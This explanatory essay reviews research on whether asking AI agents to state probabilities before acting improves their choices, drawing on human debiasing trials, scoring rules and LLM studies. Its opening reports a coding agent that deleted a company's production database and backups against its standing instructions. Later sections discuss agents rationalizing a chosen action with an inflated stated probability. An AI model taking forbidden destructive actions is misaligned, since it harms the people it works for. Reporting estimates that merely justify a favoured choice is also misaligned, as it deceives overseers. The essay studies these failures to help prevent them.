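# Does asking AI agents to state probabilities before acting improve their decisions?

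## How a stated probability could change a decision

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions, such as editing code or placing orders, to complete a task someone has set it. Many of those actions depend on facts the agent has not confirmed. Developers can make an agent write down how likely the relevant facts are before it chooses, hoping that it will then base its choice on the evidence and that its goal will be less likely to bias its reading of the situation. Much of the theory comes from earlier work with people. Scoring methods meant to encourage weather forecasters to give honest probabilities date from 1950, and experimental economists often ask people for their beliefs around the time of a choice.

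For example, in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that runs a rental management platform. The agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inside the programming tool Cursor, had hit an obstacle during a routine task and tried to clear it by deleting a storage volume on the hosting service Railway. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the backups were also deleted and the outage lasted 30 hours. In an explanation quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only "staging", the copy of a system that developers use for testing, and had not checked. Its standing instructions forbade certain destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

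An explanation given after the event is weak evidence of what drove the deletion, but the choice the agent faced is clear enough. It could proceed (delete the volume) or hold (stop, check, or ask a person), and the right choice depended on whether the deletion would affect only staging, which was uncertain. Suppose the agent had been required to fill in a line labeled "probability that this affects only staging" before deleting anything. Its answer would be a *stated probability*, the number a person or model reports when asked how likely something is. Asking for that number, whether by a prompt, a form or a scoring rule, is called *elicitation*. The stated probability may not match whatever drives the agent's choice.

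A developer can obtain the probability in several ways. The developer can add a line to the prompt asking the agent for it, which leaves the model unchanged and draws on whatever estimate the agent would have formed anyway. The developer can also train the model, rewarding it for probabilities that prove accurate over many cases, to try to improve its estimates. Or the developer can get the probability from another source, such as a statistical forecast or a second model, and give it to the agent as an input, which bypasses the agent's own estimate.

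In *same-context elicitation*, the model can see the stated probability when it chooses. In *separate-context elicitation*, the probability comes from another conversation, so it cannot affect the choice unless someone passes it on. When the uncertain event is the agent's own success, *in-advance confidence* is an estimate of success given before attempting the task, and *after-the-fact confidence* is one given after producing an answer. Only in-advance confidence is available to an agent deciding whether to take on a job.

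### How a goal gets into the decision

The coding agent had a task to finish, and deletion looked like a quick way to finish it. *Goal contamination* happens when a goal or wish shifts an estimate of the facts, or the choice itself, further than the evidence and the stated downsides justify. Goals should still influence choices. If waiting would ruin the task, for example, the agent should count that as a downside of waiting.

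An agent's goal can distort its probability estimate or lead it to act against that estimate. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that deleting a volume is safe. In the first case, the goal raises the agent's estimate to 97%, and the agent acts sensibly given that number. In the second, the agent correctly estimates 60%, which is far too low for an irreversible action, but deletes the volume anyway. The customer loses the database either way, but having the agent state a probability before acting has very different effects in the two cases.

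Writing down a probability can help when an agent has a sound estimate but its goal would lead it to act against that estimate. A written 60% becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next step, along with any rule setting a minimum probability for deletions. A person or a few lines of code can also compare the number with the rule and block the command. If the goal has already distorted the estimate, writing it down comes too late to prevent the error. The agent may write 97%, in which case the rule allows the deletion and the log contains a justification for it.

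People show the bent estimate clearly. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a traffic accident and a $100,000 claim, and made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before bargaining, each student wrote down a guess at what a judge had awarded, with money or course points for coming close. The plaintiffs' guesses still exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average. Thirty-five percent of the pairs failed to settle within half an hour, even though every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. So a written forecast with a reward for accuracy left a large bias standing. (No group skipped the forecast, so the experiment cannot show whether writing one helped a little.)

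Half the pairs were also told to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. With 49 pairs in all, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The successful instruction was different because it sent people back to the evidence they had been neglecting.

Larger rewards for accuracy also seem to improve judgment only by prompting useful effort. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, 2022) asked people to identify which of two patterns they saw on a screen, where one pattern could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Their answers had no effect on the shock, so they could only lose by misreading the pattern, yet they were less accurate when the true pattern was the unpleasant one. In three experiments, accuracy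 bonuses that varied by factors of up to 200 did not reduce this wishful thinking, although people took longer and reported concentrating harder. In a fourth experiment, people could identify the pattern by slow counting. About 40% of participants counted more often when the bonus was higher, and those participants became more accurate and less wishful. The 2024 version, published under the same title with five experiments and 1,714 participants, keeps the conclusion that incentives help only where effort can improve accuracy.

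Stating a probability does not by itself correct a distorted estimate, but it could prompt an agent to look for information that does. For example, a coding agent asked for a probability might first read the hosting service's documentation, and that reading could well correct its estimate. Telling the agent to read the documentation might have worked as well, without asking for a probability.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for overriding a language model's choice with one calculated from its stated confidence. Models could answer or skip test questions, with one point for a right answer, none for skipping, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence barely changed and they kept answering almost every question. Instructing them to use their confidence in deciding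 whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then made the choice for the models, picking whichever option had the higher expected score given the model's stated confidence. On the hardest test, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models compared. The scores were still negative, partly because the models' stated confidence was far too high.

Stating a probability therefore makes it possible to correct a decision, but does not ensure that the agent corrects it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise finds an *action-belief gap*, a mismatch between what an agent does and what its stated probability would recommend. The agent's goal is only one possible cause. Wang and colleagues suspect an ingrained tendency to answer every question. A model might also get the arithmetic wrong, or act on an estimate other than the one it reports.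 In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked models as they moved through simple worlds described in text. They caution that measuring the gap does not by itself identify the cause of a given failure.

An agent may also choose an action before it states a probability. *Rationalization* means fitting the stated probability, or the reasons, to a choice that was already favoured. If deletion requires a stated probability of at least 95%, an agent already inclined to delete may simply write 95%. The output would look the same if the agent's goal had distorted the estimate itself. One way to investigate is to elicit the probability in a separate context, with the same evidence but no deletion pending, and see whether it is lower. A lower number would show that the pending choice affects the stated probability, but not whether the goal altered the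 estimate or only the report.

### What makes a number worth acting on

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the deletions it rates as 70% likely to be safe will turn out to be safe. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to claims that turn out false. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked true claim was given a higher probability than a randomly picked false one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

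A decision usually needs probabilities that are calibrated and that also separate safe actions from dangerous ones, which AUROC measures. If 70% of an agent's deletions are safe and it writes "70%" before each one, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, so a supervisor can't use the probabilities to choose which deletions to stop. If another agent writes 51% before every safe deletion and 50% before every dangerous one, its AUROC is 1, but a supervisor who takes the probabilities at face value and requires at least 80% will stop every deletion, including the safe ones.

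Getting an honest number is a separate problem, and the obvious payment scheme fails. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r and receives r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% does best by reporting 100%, because every step upwards gains more on the likelier outcome than it loses on the other. A *scoring rule* turns a report and an outcome into a payoff, and economists call a rule *proper* if reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected payoff. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, trace the most common one, the quadratic rule, to a 1950 proposal by Brier for giving weather forecasters a reason to be honest. It pays

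- 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens
- 1 − r² if it does not.

Let p be the probability the forecaster actually believes. The expected score is then

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p + p² − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term, a penalty equal to the squared distance between r and the forecaster's belief p. The penalty is zero only when r = p. A forecaster who believes 60% and reports 60% has an expected score of 0.76. Reporting 90% instead lowers the expected score by 0.3², or 0.09, to 0.67.

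A proper scoring rule gives people the best expected score for reporting what they believe, whether or not the belief is accurate. A plaintiff who sincerely expects a large award expects to score best by reporting a large award. Training is somewhat different because the model is scored on real outcomes over many cases, and probabilities that match the observed frequencies earn the highest average score. Training with a proper scoring rule can therefore push a model towards more accurate estimates as well as honest ones, at least on cases like those in the training. Describing the rule in a prompt gives the model no reward.

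The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payoff. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule that is proper for such a forecaster need not be proper for one who dislikes risk. For example, if satisfaction grows with the square root of the payoff, someone who thinks an event is 80% likely does best under the quadratic rule by reporting about 74%, which narrows the gap between the two possible payoffs. One remedy in Schotter and Trevino's survey is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. The forecaster then does best by maximizing the chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

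A harder problem, and one that applies directly to agents, arises when the forecaster has a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a private banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is above some threshold. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the threshold is 50% and the forecaster believes the probability is 30%, reporting 51% lowers the forecaster's expected score under the quadratic rule by 0.21², or about 0.044 points. The forecaster therefore gains by lying if moving the ceremony to the hall is worth more to them than 0.044 points, even though the scoring rule is working as designed.

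Boutilier proposes adjusting the forecaster's payment for their private gain from each decision, so that the payment and the gain together again reward honesty. The mayor has to know how large that gain is. If the mayor knows it only roughly, Boutilier can limit how far the forecaster will stray from the truth but cannot guarantee a truthful report. An agent that fills in its own permission line is in the forecaster's position to the extent that its training has given it a pull towards finishing tasks. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how strong that pull is.

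Some forecasts also never get corrected, because an agent that doesn't proceed does not find out what would have happened if it had. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends an earlier theorem to show that, when the forecast determines which action is taken, no proper scoring rule can strictly incentivize honest forecasts about the other actions. The decision maker can still get an honest forecast about the chosen action by rewarding the forecaster for how well the decision turns out and adding a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action attractive.

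### From the number to the choice

Even an honest, accurate 60% does not say what to do. That depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that proceeding is right, c_FP the cost of proceeding wrongly (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of holding wrongly (a false negative). Correct choices cost nothing. Proceeding then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and holding has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Proceeding is cheaper when

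(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

and moving the terms in p to one side gives

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*. If deleting the wrong database is a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary pause, the threshold is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%, so an agent that states a 95% probability of having the right database should pause. The test Wang and colleagues used has the same form. Skipping a question the model would have got right forgoes one point, so a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer puts the threshold at 10/11, or about 91%.

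*Regret* is the expected loss from the agent's action minus the expected loss from the best available action, both calculated from the true probability. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits regret into two parts to show where it arose. Both parts use the implied action, which is the one the agent should take if its stated probability is correct, and which depends on the side of the threshold that probability falls on. *Belief loss* is the expected loss from the implied action minus that from the best action. The *optimization residual* is the expected loss from the agent's actual action minus that from the implied action. The two parts always sum to regret because the expected loss from the implied action cancels.

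If c_FP = 8 and c_FN = 2, the threshold for proceeding is 0.8. If the true probability is 0.6, proceeding has an expected loss of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, and holding has an expected loss of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Holding is therefore the right choice, and the regret from proceeding is 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.0.

| Stated probability | Action | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimization residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | proceeds | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
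| 0.9 | proceeds | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | holds | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

An agent that states 0.6 and proceeds has the correct probability but acts against it, so its regret of 2.0 is all residual. An agent that states 0.9 and proceeds also has a regret of 2.0, but all of it is belief loss, because 0.9 is wrong and proceeding would be the best choice if it were right.

The agent that states 0.9 but holds is the odd case. Following its stated probability would have meant proceeding, for a loss of 2.0. It held and avoided that loss, so its residual is negative. It may have acted on a better estimate than the one it reported, or it may just have been timid. Either way, a supervisor who forced this agent to follow its stated probability would make its decisions worse, because matching actions to stated probabilities helps only when those probabilities are good enough.

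Belief loss ignores errors that do not move the estimate across the threshold. An agent that says 0.7 here and holds has misjudged the probability by ten points but lost nothing. The split between belief loss and the residual is also not enough to identify goal contamination. Belief loss can occur because a goal pushed the estimate across the threshold, because the agent was ignorant, or because it made up a number to justify a choice it already favoured. The residual can come from a goal overriding a sound estimate or from bad arithmetic.

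### What a fair test needs

If a developer instructs a coding agent to state probabilities before acting and sees fewer disasters the following month, the reason may be that the tasks were easier. A fair test gives the same agent the same decisions with and without the instruction.

That comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of stating a probability. An agent that has to produce one usually writes more before acting, and more reasoning can improve a choice whatever the reasoning is about. Sun and colleagues saw this when extended thinking alone shrank the residuals of several models. The test therefore needs another arm in which the agent thinks about the decision for an equal amount but states no probability. If that arm does as well, stating the number added nothing. *Reactivity*, a change in performance caused by being asked to report on it, also occurs in people. In some experiments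 in Schotter and Trevino's survey, asking for beliefs changed what participants did, while in others it made no detectable difference.

To judge an agent's decisions, researchers need to know the outcomes and how bad each kind of error is. The agent also needs to know how bad each error is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions when an AI system assisted them. Only 10 had given participants, in at least one condition, enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. In the other 29, someone who appeared biased might have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind. Hullman and colleagues also warn against judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. Taking an umbrella on a good forecast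 of rain is not a mistake even if the day stays dry. Researchers can compute regret directly if they know the true probability, as in an artificial task. If they know only the outcomes, they need enough cases for luck to average out.

The standard of comparison should have no more information than the agent had. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), an agent restocks a simulated store for 26 weeks while six hidden factors affecting sales change over time. A reference player that could see these factors would beat every agent, and the shortfall would combine losses from not knowing about the factors with losses from knowing but not acting. To avoid this, *STOCKTAKE* compares agents with a player that has to infer the factors from the same weekly signs.

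The losses from wrong decisions should also vary from case to case, because stating a probability might make an agent more hesitant across the board. If proceeding wrongly has a loss of 8 and holding wrongly has a loss of 2, the threshold for proceeding is 0.8. With a true probability of 0.6, holding is the better choice, so an agent that is merely hesitant appears to have good judgment. If the two losses are swapped, the threshold falls to 0.2, and holding has an expected loss of 4.8, compared with 0.8 for proceeding.

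## Trials that train people to correct their biases

Psychologists have run many controlled trials of debiasing, but most test whether teaching people about biases makes them less biased, not whether requiring them to state probabilities does. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials of such training in education, with 10,941 participants and 383 measurements of its effect. Across 160 of those measurements, from 41 studies, the training reduced bias by an average of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

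The statistic g is the gap between the trained and untrained averages, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.26 means the average trained student is less biased than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if the training had no effect.

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, and training reduced some biases much more easily than others. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post about the review, the researchers write that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but confirmation bias, the habit of seeking out and overweighting evidence for what one already believes, was "almost impossible to budge". Educational games worked better than lectures, and teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one.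 In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Swaryandini suggests that feedback matters because people mostly remember the times they were right, since nobody tells them when they were wrong.

Writing probabilities down lets people compare their confidence with the outcomes, which is probably the best argument for it in this literature. Someone who put 90% on each of twenty predictions and got twelve right can see that they were overconfident, which they couldn't see if they had only felt sure. But this feedback comes after the outcomes are known, so it doesn't help with the decision at hand.

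The true average may be smaller than 0.26. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and found some risk that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They also leave open whether the gains carry over from classroom exercises to real decisions. But longer training may achieve more. Bishop (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, reports on a semester-long course in which students learned rules, committed to them, and then practiced recognizing when they were likely to forget them. They showed smaller biases than students in other philosophy classes for every rule except the one against the gambler's fallacy. These differences were above 0.80 and lasted up to 16 months.

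### Risk analysts and a racing team

Training worked better against confirmation bias in a trial with professional risk analysts. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, recruited 118 master's students and 71 analysts who contributed to a European country's national risk assessment, over half of all such analysts there. Participants filled in a questionnaire, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, worked through a business case as a group and then filled in a second questionnaire. Fifty-six analysts and 116 students completed both questionnaires.

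Some questions used a well-known puzzle about testing a rule, such as the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Turning over an odd number could expose a violation, but many people turn over an even number, which could only fit the rule. Heerma van Voss and colleagues scored each answer as 1 if it showed confirmation bias and 0 if it did not. Scores fell by similar amounts in both groups after the training, on questions about floods and terrorism as well as on general ones. A good deal of bias remained, with analysts averaging above 0.35 and students above 0.45 on every measurement after the training.

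No untrained group answered both questionnaires, so some of the improvement may come from having seen similar puzzles an hour earlier. Half of the participants took the two sets of questions in reverse order, so the improvement can't be explained by the second set being easier. The second test also came straight after the lesson, and nobody checked whether the analysts' actual estimates of floods or wars improved. The trial is therefore only weak evidence against the review's less encouraging finding on confirmation bias.

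It also measured how biased people thought they were. Analysts and students both rated themselves as less biased than average, and these ratings barely correlated with their confirmation bias scores, before or after the training. So asking people whether a wish is influencing their judgment is unlikely to reveal much.

The group exercise was Carter Racing, a case that disguises NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger as a decision about whether a racing team should compete. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge had earlier used the same case as a test, and their result is more relevant here because it measures a choice. Graduate business students played a debiasing computer game either before or after they worked on the case in a course. Read correctly, the data in the case show that an engine failure is nearly certain at that day's low temperature. According to PsyPost's *Rewiring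 decision making*, students who trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, which fitted their initial hypothesis. Students picked their own training dates, so more motivated students might have trained earlier, but the effect held among those who trained within a day before or after the case. However, this was a classroom exercise with no real race at stake.

### Changing the person or changing the form

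Training is only one way to reduce bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviews 100 experiments on two kinds of intervention. *Debiasing* uses training, warnings or feedback to change how the decision-maker thinks, and it requires effort from that person. *Choice architecture* changes how the decision is laid out, for example by making one option the default. It requires no extra effort from the decision-maker, but someone must work out the better option beforehand. Of the experiments, 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and 6 combined the two.

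Requiring a probability on a form doesn't fit neatly into either group. It changes the form, as choice architecture does, but it favours no option, and the person still has to do the thinking. By these definitions it is closest to the combined interventions, because the form prompts that thinking. Adding a rule that blocks any deletion rated below 99.9% is much closer to choice architecture. Whoever writes the rule needs to know how bad each kind of mistake would be, but not whether a particular deletion is safe, although the rule still depends on the number that someone enters.

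We don't know which approach works better, because Fasolo and colleagues found no experiment that directly compared debiasing with choice architecture, and the few interventions that combined them had mixed results. They propose, for future research to test, that debiasing suits uncertain, unfamiliar decisions, where nobody can name the right option in advance, and that choice architecture suits stable, repeated ones. Only 5 of the 32 debiasing experiments took place in the field.

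An agent could use several of the techniques in their review when it states a probability. In the most common thinking strategy, people argue against their first belief. Babcock and colleagues used a version of this when they told students to list the weaknesses in their own case, which helped the students settle. In another technique, people make an estimate, make a second one based on different assumptions, and average the two. Herzog and Hertwig found in 2009 that this made individual estimates significantly more accurate.

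### Does wanting something make it seem likelier?

Debiasing courses mostly deal with errors of reasoning, whereas the worry about an AI agent is that its goal will bias its estimates. The human equivalent is wishful thinking, and the evidence for it is not straightforward. Football fans expect their team to win, but that may be because they chose a good team. To isolate the effect of wanting an outcome, an experimenter has to vary what people want while keeping the evidence the same.

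Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people more likely to predict it. In many of them, participants learned what share of a pack of cards was marked and whether drawing a marked card would win or lose them something. In one experiment from 1953, 61% of students predicted a marked card when it would win them points, and 48% did when it would lose them points. Across 12 samples with 841 people, wanting a marked card multiplied the odds of predicting one by 2.26, which is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% of people predicting it. Rewarding accuracy or urging people to be accurate made no clear difference to this effect, though only a few studies allowed the comparison.

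When experimenters asked how likely the card was, participants' wishes had almost no average influence on their answers (g = 0.01, interval −0.10 to 0.12, nine samples, 286 people). This is less encouraging for asking agents for probabilities than it seems, because participants already knew the odds. A person who knows that half the cards carry a mark can answer 50%, whatever they hope for.

A coding agent about to delete a volume has no such figure to copy. Its position is closer to that of people judging real contests, where wanting an outcome did shift likelihood judgments, by g = 0.20 on average. That estimate comes from only five experiments with 409 people, and the results varied widely. In one of them, Klein offered people $15 if a particular competitor won an estimation contest. The offer raised the competitor's judged chances among people who had seen the first-round result, but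 had no effect on people who knew nothing about how the contest was going. The bias therefore seems to have needed some evidence to interpret, and the plaintiffs and defendants in the traffic case had 27 pages of it.

Researchers later studied why people's wishes affect their predictions more than their likelihood judgments. Windschitl (2010) proposed that picking one of two outcomes feels like guessing, that people guess hopefully, and that a sliding scale removes this feeling. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, tested this by giving the prediction and likelihood questions the same two possible answers. They showed 269 students the closing minutes of a college basketball game and promised each a candy bar if a team picked by coin flip won. The video stopped with ten seconds left and one point between the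 teams. Some students then said which team would win, and others said which team was more likely to win. A further experiment used an obstacle race between two athletes and added a group that answered on a six-point scale.

The table gives the share of people who favoured the side that was ahead, split by which side they wanted to win. If wishes had no influence, the two percentages in each row would be about equal.

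| Contest and question | Wanted the leader to win | Wanted the other side to win | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball: who will win? | 76.3% | 25.9% | 50 points |
| Basketball: who is more likely to win? | 70.5% | 68.9% | 2 points |
| Race: who will win? | 82.6% | 17.7% | 65 points |
| Race: who is more likely to win? | 84.7% | 55.8% | 29 points |
| Race: six-point likelihood scale | 84.2% | 60.0% | 24 points |

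The word "likely" produced most of the reduction in bias, even when people chose between two buttons instead of using a sliding scale. Park and colleagues think people take a request for a prediction as leaving room for a hunch, and a question about likelihood as a request to assess the evidence. The wording made a difference only for people whose side was behind, and whose wishes therefore conflicted with the evidence. It did not remove the bias, since in the race people's wishes still shifted their likelihood judgments by 24 to 29 points.

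For an agent, it matters more whether it acts on its likelihood judgment or its hopeful prediction. *Behaving Optimistically* (Stuart, Windschitl and colleagues, 2015) found in five studies that people tended to prepare as if the outcome they wanted was coming. Park and colleagues included a similar choice after the basketball forecasts and report that its results followed the predictions very closely. This measure was exploratory, but it suggests that people can judge the odds soberly and still act on hope. Park and colleagues also cite a study by Milkov in which many oil-well experts predicted success for wells that they themselves gave less than a 30% chance.

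People sometimes know which outcome is most likely but predict a different one, even when they aren't wishing for it. *Prediction that conflicts with judgment* describes people who do this because even the most likely outcome has a low probability and the result feels impossible to foresee. They go with a gut feeling or pick at random instead. The mismatch shrinks when they advise someone else.

Experience does not seem to correct wishful forecasts either. Massey (2011) suggested that experience may help people tell likely wins from unlikely ones without reducing their optimism, because extra knowledge also gives them reasons to be hopeful. The study's abstract, quoted in *Can we be objective about future outcomes? (2011)*, reports that fans were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks, and that their preferences drove this optimism. In the education trials, by contrast, feedback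 reduced overconfidence. Feedback may correct general overconfidence more easily than hope for a particular team.

### Training people to give better probabilities

Forecasting tournaments are closer to the case of an agent that must state a number. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a contest in which five university-based groups tried to produce the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report that one thing that worked for their group was a short course in probability. It taught forecasters to start from how often the event had happened in a set of similar past cases, called a *reference class*, and to average estimates when they had several.

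*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training through four years of tournaments. The training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over the control condition. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, a version of the quadratic rule that counts errors, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that then happens is off by 0.3 on each of the two outcomes and scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Cutting that score by 6 to 11% is equivalent to forecasting 71% or 72% instead.

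That small difference understates the effect of the training, because much of a Brier score comes from luck, which no training can remove. If events have a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will still average 0.42 on them. The trained forecasters must therefore have removed a larger share of the error that training could reduce. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and calls this training a rare exception.

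Both the trained and the untrained forecasters stated probabilities, which were needed to calculate their Brier scores. The 6 to 11% improvement is therefore the effect of adding the lesson, and it doesn't show what effect stating probabilities had by itself. Separate experiments compare asking for probabilities with not asking. The forecasters also didn't have to act on their forecasts, so even a large gain in accuracy wouldn't show whether better forecasts lead to better decisions.

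Training was also only one of the things that distinguished good forecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis (2015)* found that accuracy was also predicted by cognitive ability, political knowledge, how long people deliberated and how often they updated their forecasts. These are correlations, and people who care more may deliberate longer, update more often and do other things that improve their accuracy. Still, they give a reason to doubt that stating a probability once, just before acting, captures much of what good forecasters do.

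### From people to language models

These effect sizes do not transfer to models. A g of 0.26 measures the effect of training relative to the spread among students, and nothing suggests that repeated runs of one model have a similar spread. The causes of bias may also differ. Park and colleagues attribute hopeful predictions to motives such as wanting to feel good about the future or to show support for a side. A coding agent's bias towards finishing a task may come from its training rather than from any of these motives.

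Models also learn differently from people. A student who practices with feedback carries the skill to the next problem. Putting a paragraph about confirmation bias in a model's prompt is similar to giving a lecture, the weaker form of teaching in the education trials, and the effect ends with the conversation unless the developer includes the paragraph in every prompt. Training a model on forecasts scored against real outcomes is closer to practice with feedback. The human trials give reason to check whether this training also keeps a goal from biasing the model's judgments or only makes the model less overconfident in general.

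The effect of asking "how likely is it?" instead of "will it?" has a better chance of carrying over from people to AI agents. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have learned to answer "will it?" with a hunch and "how likely is it?" with an assessment. This is a guess, but it is easy to test. A developer could ask one group of agents whether a deletion will affect only staging and another group how likely that is, then compare their answers with what the evidence supports.

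The coin flip in the basketball experiment can be applied to agents without any assumption about how models work. A tester can give an agent the same logs and documentation many times, and randomly vary whether deleting the volume would finish its task or make no difference to it. The evidence about what the volume contains stays the same. If the agent gives "staging only" a higher probability when deletion would finish the task, the goal has contaminated its estimate. If the probabilities match but the agent deletes more often than the stated consequences justify when deletion would finish the task, the goal has contaminated its choice, and a better-worded question about likelihood would not help.

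## Asking people for confidence or a forecast before they choose

Psychologists and economists have tested how asking for a probability or a forecast by itself affects people's choices, mostly because they worried that their questions were disturbing the behavior they wanted to measure. Psychologists have some people rate their confidence as they work through a test, while others take the same test without ratings. Economists ask some players to forecast an opponent's move in a simple game, while others just play. The researchers don't teach anyone about bias, so any difference in the choices comes from the question.

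In most of the confidence experiments, people rate their confidence after they answer. The rating can still affect that answer if people know it is coming, and it can affect later answers by changing how they approach the next item.

### Confidence ratings on a reasoning test

*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews when asking people to rate their confidence helps their performance and when it harms it. Much of the evidence comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. Students who rated their confidence after each item scored higher than students who did not, and took no longer. In a follow-up with older adults, ratings raised the scores of people who had described themselves as good reasoners and lowered the scores of people who had not, even after the researchers controlled for measured reasoning ability.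 Business managers scored lower in a study with ratings than in a similar one without them. The ratings seemed to help the managers on easy items and hurt them on hard ones. Ratings made no difference on general knowledge questions.

Rating each answer also made people worse at judging their overall performance afterwards. Their final estimates stayed closer to their predictions from before the test. Double and Birney attribute this to ratings drawing people's attention to what they already believe about their ability and away from how the work is going.

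In a meta-analysis of 94 studies, people who voiced their thoughts performed about the same as people who worked in silence, but people who had to explain their thoughts performed better. Stating a probability requires less than giving an explanation, so a developer who wants this improvement should probably ask an agent for reasons as well as a number.

The closest thing in this literature to stating confidence in advance is a *judgment of learning*, in which people who have just studied a pair of words estimate how likely they are to recall it later. On average, giving these estimates slightly improves memory for related pairs and has no effect on unrelated ones, although the results vary a lot. In five experiments, Mitchum, Kelley and Fox found that when a list mixed both kinds, giving estimates could make people remember fewer of the unrelated pairs. The researchers suggested that estimating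 success led people to spend their study time on the easier pairs. Consistent with this, the harm appeared only when people controlled their own study time. An agent that has to estimate its chance of success, and can choose what to work on, might favour easier work in the same way.

### The word "confident"

If confidence ratings work by reminding people of their self-image, the reminder should work without the rating. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) tested this with 102 online workers who each attempted 12 Raven's puzzles. Before starting, everyone predicted their score. After each puzzle, one group rated how confident they were in their answer. A second group looked at two colored squares and rated how confident they were that the colors matched. A control group rated how closely the colors matched. Neither group that rated squares had a reason to reflect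 on their puzzle answers, but the second group repeatedly saw the word "confident".

Average scores hardly differed, at 7.06 out of 12 for the people rating their answers, 7.18 for those rating squares with the word "confident", and 6.88 for the control group. But in both groups that saw the word "confident", people who had predicted a high score did better than people in the control group who had made similar predictions. Reflecting on the puzzles seems to have added nothing to the effect of seeing the word.

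A second experiment, with 121 people, added a group that rated how *likely* it was that their answer was correct. This time, people who had predicted a low score did worse than the control group when the question used "confident", but about the same when it used "likely". Double and Birney conclude that rewording the question neutralizes the effect.

Two small experiments with different patterns of results don't establish that the word "confident" primed people, though that is a reasonable guess about the mechanism. In the second experiment, the "confident" and "likely" groups did not differ significantly, so both wordings may have had much the same effect. The researchers also excluded everyone who solved two puzzles or fewer, which removed 23 of 125 people from the first experiment and 41 of 162 from the second. If the ratings affected who did very badly, those exclusions could distort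 the comparison.

The wording may also affect how useful the ratings are. Double and Birney measured how well each group's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, using a statistic that is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the separation is perfect. It was 0.68 for the group asked with the word "confident" and 0.44 for the group asked with "likely". Park and colleagues had found that "likely" made people's forecasts of a game less wishful, so the word may reduce wishful thinking but also make ratings less informative. A developer choosing how to phrase the question for an agent would have to test how the wording affects both the agent's choices and the probabilities it states.

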